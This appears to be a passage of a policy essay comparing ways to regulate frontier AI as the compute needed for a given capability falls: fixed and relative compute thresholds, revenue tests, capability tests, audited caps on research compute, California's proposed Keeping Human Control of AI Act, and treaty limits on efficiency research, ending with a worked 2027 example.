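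A regulator could instead lower the threshold on a schedule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the EU would need a threshold of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by 2028 to keep covering what 10^25 FLOP could achieve in 2026. At 2024 rental prices, a training run of that size costs less than $800,000, so the rule would then cover many university groups and small startups.

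### Tests of the developer's size

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, wants lawmakers to use revenue to decide which small companies to exempt. The firm's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that other tests, such as compute or training cost, often fail to keep pace with the technology or are too hard to calculate. It adds that small AI teams can build costly models, so a cost test may cover a company with few employees and hardly any customers. Such companies do exist, though the firm has a financial interest in exempting them.

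Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, takes the opposite view, calling compute thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Most companies that use AI never train a large model, so a compute threshold exempts them however much they earn. A revenue test alone would cover even a supermarket chain that fine-tunes a small model for its website.

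A size test without any compute threshold does not depend on premise 1 or premise 3. If a large company finds a way to train a dangerous model very cheaply, the law still applies. The test relies heavily on premise 2, because it assumes that small developers cannot build anything dangerous. Spending on AI research is a better measure of size than revenue, because a company may need thousands of experiments to find an efficient method, and their cost appears in its research budget even if the final training run is cheap. However, a competitor that copies the method avoids most of that cost and would escape a spending test too.

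As long as only rich companies can train dangerous models, a single rule can cover those models and spare everyone else. As the compute requirement falls, more small developers can train them, and lawmakers must either miss some dangerous models or regulate some small developers.

### Tests of capability

Lawmakers could avoid this choice by regulating models according to what they can do. The EU already has a rule of this kind, which lets it designate models below its threshold if their capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

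Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, want the US government to measure frontier models regularly and tighten or relax other rules according to the results. The measurements could include the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and would include private tests that developers can't prepare for. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. A company that passed one of these thresholds would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other research or to new applications.

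Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the law might require less than a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That figure is only an example, and it is permissive, because a company that stayed at 1 percent every month would run an 11 percent risk over a year. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse the rule more easily than a simple limit on compute.

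Capability tests replace the first three premises with the assumption that the tests would reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one. They also require the assumption that a model that passes is safe, which is a stricter version of the first half of premise 4. A regulator would still need a filter to decide which models to test.

Compute could do that job at a much lower threshold. Suppose an automated test costs $10,000 and would prevent $1 billion in damage if it caught a dangerous model. The test is worthwhile under the break-even formula for compute thresholds if at least one model in 100,000 is dangerous, compared with one in a thousand for a $1 million examination. Regulators could run the cheap test on every model above 10^24 FLOP and thoroughly examine only those with high scores. But the cheap test misses more, especially if a dangerous ability appears only when somebody gives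 the model better tools.

### A cap on research compute

All of these rules apply to a finished or planned model. A limit on research compute would apply earlier, to the work that produces more capable models and reduces the compute needed to train them. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Larsen and Dean's November 2026 plan is the most detailed proposal for how companies could do this.

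Under the plan, a company logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours, the user and the data. It then separates capabilities research from everything else. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models even slightly more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The category includes experiments on algorithms and data, training, and the AI agents that help with either. They suggest that companies publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly selected projects from outside capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the results.

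In the main example, a company devotes 66 percent of its compute to capabilities before the cap and 20 percent afterward. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for safety research and similar work rises from 4 to 11 percent.

Their estimate of a one-year delay is for a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Going from 66 to 15 percent reduces research compute 4.4-fold. If the company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, the time it needs to regain the old amount of research compute is

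ln(4.4)/ln(3.3) ≈ 1.2 years

A fixed percentage cap reduces research compute once, after which it grows as fast as before. To keep research compute constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap every year, from 15 percent in 2027 to about 4.5 percent in 2028 and 1.4 percent in 2029.

Economists disagree about whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated researchers, but the cap avoids part of that dispute. Automated researchers and their experiments use compute from the same 15 percent, so a company could not make up for fewer experiments by running more agents. It could still hire more people or use its allowance more efficiently.

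The cap relies on a version of premise 1, that progress takes compute, and on part of premise 2, that a few companies own most of the compute that matters. It is meant to slow the fall in the compute requirement at the companies it covers, so it doesn't depend on that fall being slow already. Other developers could keep improving their methods, although Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

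### Checking and designing the cap

Companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They could rent chips that the auditor doesn't know about or describe capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version of their plan is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditor. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capabilities might be using 21 percent, or 1.4 times its allowance.

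Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that regulators need audits of this kind to enforce nearly any limit on AI research, including limits that don't mention compute. Without them, a company forbidden to use its newest model for research could do so on unmonitored chips.

In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for "transparent" safety work, leaving at most 5 percent for research they could keep secret. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work, so it would gain little by hiding capabilities research there. Auditors could therefore avoid some arguments about what counts as safety research.

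In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax on use below it, and a limit on the size of individual training runs in case companies evade the cap. The tax would let a company continue its most valuable experiments if it was willing to pay for them.

Under a deployment lag, a company could use only older models to automate its research. Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of perhaps nine months. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, a nine-month-old model has about an eighth as much as the newest one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a 2026 LessWrong post, elifland and romeo judge a compute cap to be about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while the benefits of a lag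 last longer.

A company can take compute for safety research from customers instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities, safety and customers, under a regulator that limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe without extra safety work is 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces it to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

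If Gan is right, most of the benefit of a cap might come from requiring safety research rather than from slowing everything else. But Gan's model assumes that more compute for safety research reliably lowers the danger, and the regulator in the model can't delay capabilities for long. Larsen and Dean want a delay mainly to give governments time to set up a more durable regime, which extra safety research at one company can't replace.

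### California's proposed cap

California may be the first government to try such a cap. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute among research and development, risk mitigation and customers. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the compute used for research, require a minimum share for risk mitigation, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research.

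The bill resembles Larsen and Dean's plan in its audited reports and its limits on research compute, but Becker adds a form of deployment lag. News accounts of the bill give no percentage for the cap and differ on how automatic it would be. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that companies would face a cap and a waiting period, and that the office would adjust both every quarter. A second Focal News article, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes a power to intervene when AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. Data Governance Signal adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

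This difference matters for a rule meant to keep up with better methods, because a cap that applies from the start slows research while officials collect evidence. If they must first prove that progress is dangerously fast, the research continues in the meantime. Quarterly adjustments, however, would let the office lower the cap as companies bought more chips, while Larsen and Dean's single percentage would stay the same.

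Even if the legislature passes the bill in 2027, it would normally take effect a year later than the date in Larsen and Dean's estimate. Becker says the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. Those laboratories do much of the research that lowers the compute requirement, but once a method becomes public, a sixth company can use it without any limit.

Newsom's recommendations from November also call for a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes this as AI designing its successor "without human input". A company could argue that it had avoided this if one employee approved each new design. A limit on compute would be harder to evade, because the chips would be running whether or not an employee approved the designs. State Senator Jerry McNerney has introduced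 a separate bill that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement.

### Restricting research on efficiency

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose goes further by restricting research into better training methods. If the restrictions worked, the assumption of a fixed compute requirement would hold, and a ceiling on training could stay at the same number for years.

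Enforcing this would be much harder than counting chips, because inspectors can't find small experiments by looking for large data centers. The best argument that enforcement could work comes from the MIT finding that some of the most important methods save much more compute at large scale. If researchers have to run large experiments to learn which ideas are valuable, a government could monitor only those experiments. It would still miss methods that work at every scale, along with any others that researchers could identify from small experiments.

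The restriction would also limit freedom of inquiry, because it would apply to papers, lectures and published code. Much of this work has benefits unrelated to dangerous AI. More efficient training, for example, uses less electricity and lets universities build models they could not otherwise afford. Officials would often have to judge an idea before anyone knew what it could do. Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better method for tasks such as translation, and a committee reviewing it then would have had little reason to think it dangerous.

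The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an international agreement, keeps more of this freedom. Companies could develop new algorithms but would have to make them public, and an international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the forbidden methods would accumulate, and that a company or government that broke the agreement could start using all of them almost immediately.

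The stock of chips would grow too. Under Plan A, total compute would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, it might take less than a day.

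A ban on the research itself would stop the stock of methods from growing, but it would restrict inquiry more. The stock of chips could still grow unless governments also limited chip production. Under either approach, the danger grows if the restriction ends before people are ready, so the second half of premise 4 matters even more than under natural scarcity.

A cap on research compute is a milder way to slow the same research. Scientists could publish and discuss any idea, but companies would have fewer chips for testing it. The compute requirement would keep falling, but more slowly, so regulators would still have to revise their thresholds.

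### A test case from 2027

Suppose a startup finishes training a model in June 2027 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model matches a frontier model from June 2026 that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute requirement has fallen tenfold in a year, the median rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If the requirement fell threefold a year instead, a tenfold drop would take a little over two years. The startup's training run costs about $3.5 million at 2024 rental prices and takes about ten weeks on 2,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed.

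The table shows when each rule would cover this model and what would change if one of the five leading laboratories had trained it.

| Rule | Startup | Leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 | After training, if the Commission designates the model | The same |
| California's threshold of 10^26 | No | Not as a frontier model |
| A tenth of the largest training run | No | No |
| $500 million in revenue, with no compute threshold | Once it earns that much | Before training |
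| Capability test | When somebody tests it | When somebody tests it |
| California's proposed cap on research compute | No | Before training, but only as part of the research total |
| Treaty ceiling of 10^24 | Before training, which the treaty forbids | The same |

Revising the thresholds would help, but probably not in time. The EU would have to cut its threshold by more than half. If the Commission acted as soon as the model appeared in June, the change could take effect between September and December. California would have to cut its threshold to less than a twentieth of its current level. The department's first report is due before anyone has trained the model, so the department would have to anticipate the problem for a new threshold to apply by January 2028. If it waited until its next report to recommend the change, the law would probably not take effect until January 2029.

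A relative threshold would never fall to the amount of compute the startup used. Even if the largest run in June 2027 is no bigger than Grok 4's, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, ten times that amount, and it would rise as the largest runs grew.

Among these rules, only the treaty ceiling stops the startup before it trains the model, because its limit is low enough to forbid any model of that size, dangerous or harmless.

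A domestic law could provide early warning with less burden by requiring every developer to notify the government before a training run above 10^24 FLOP and to run a standard capability test afterward. The startup would have to give notice in the spring of 2027, and officials would learn in June that its model matched the previous year's frontier. The rule would also cover many training runs that cost as little as $700,000. If the compute requirement fell tenfold again, by June 2028 another developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, for about $350,000, without having to notify anyone.
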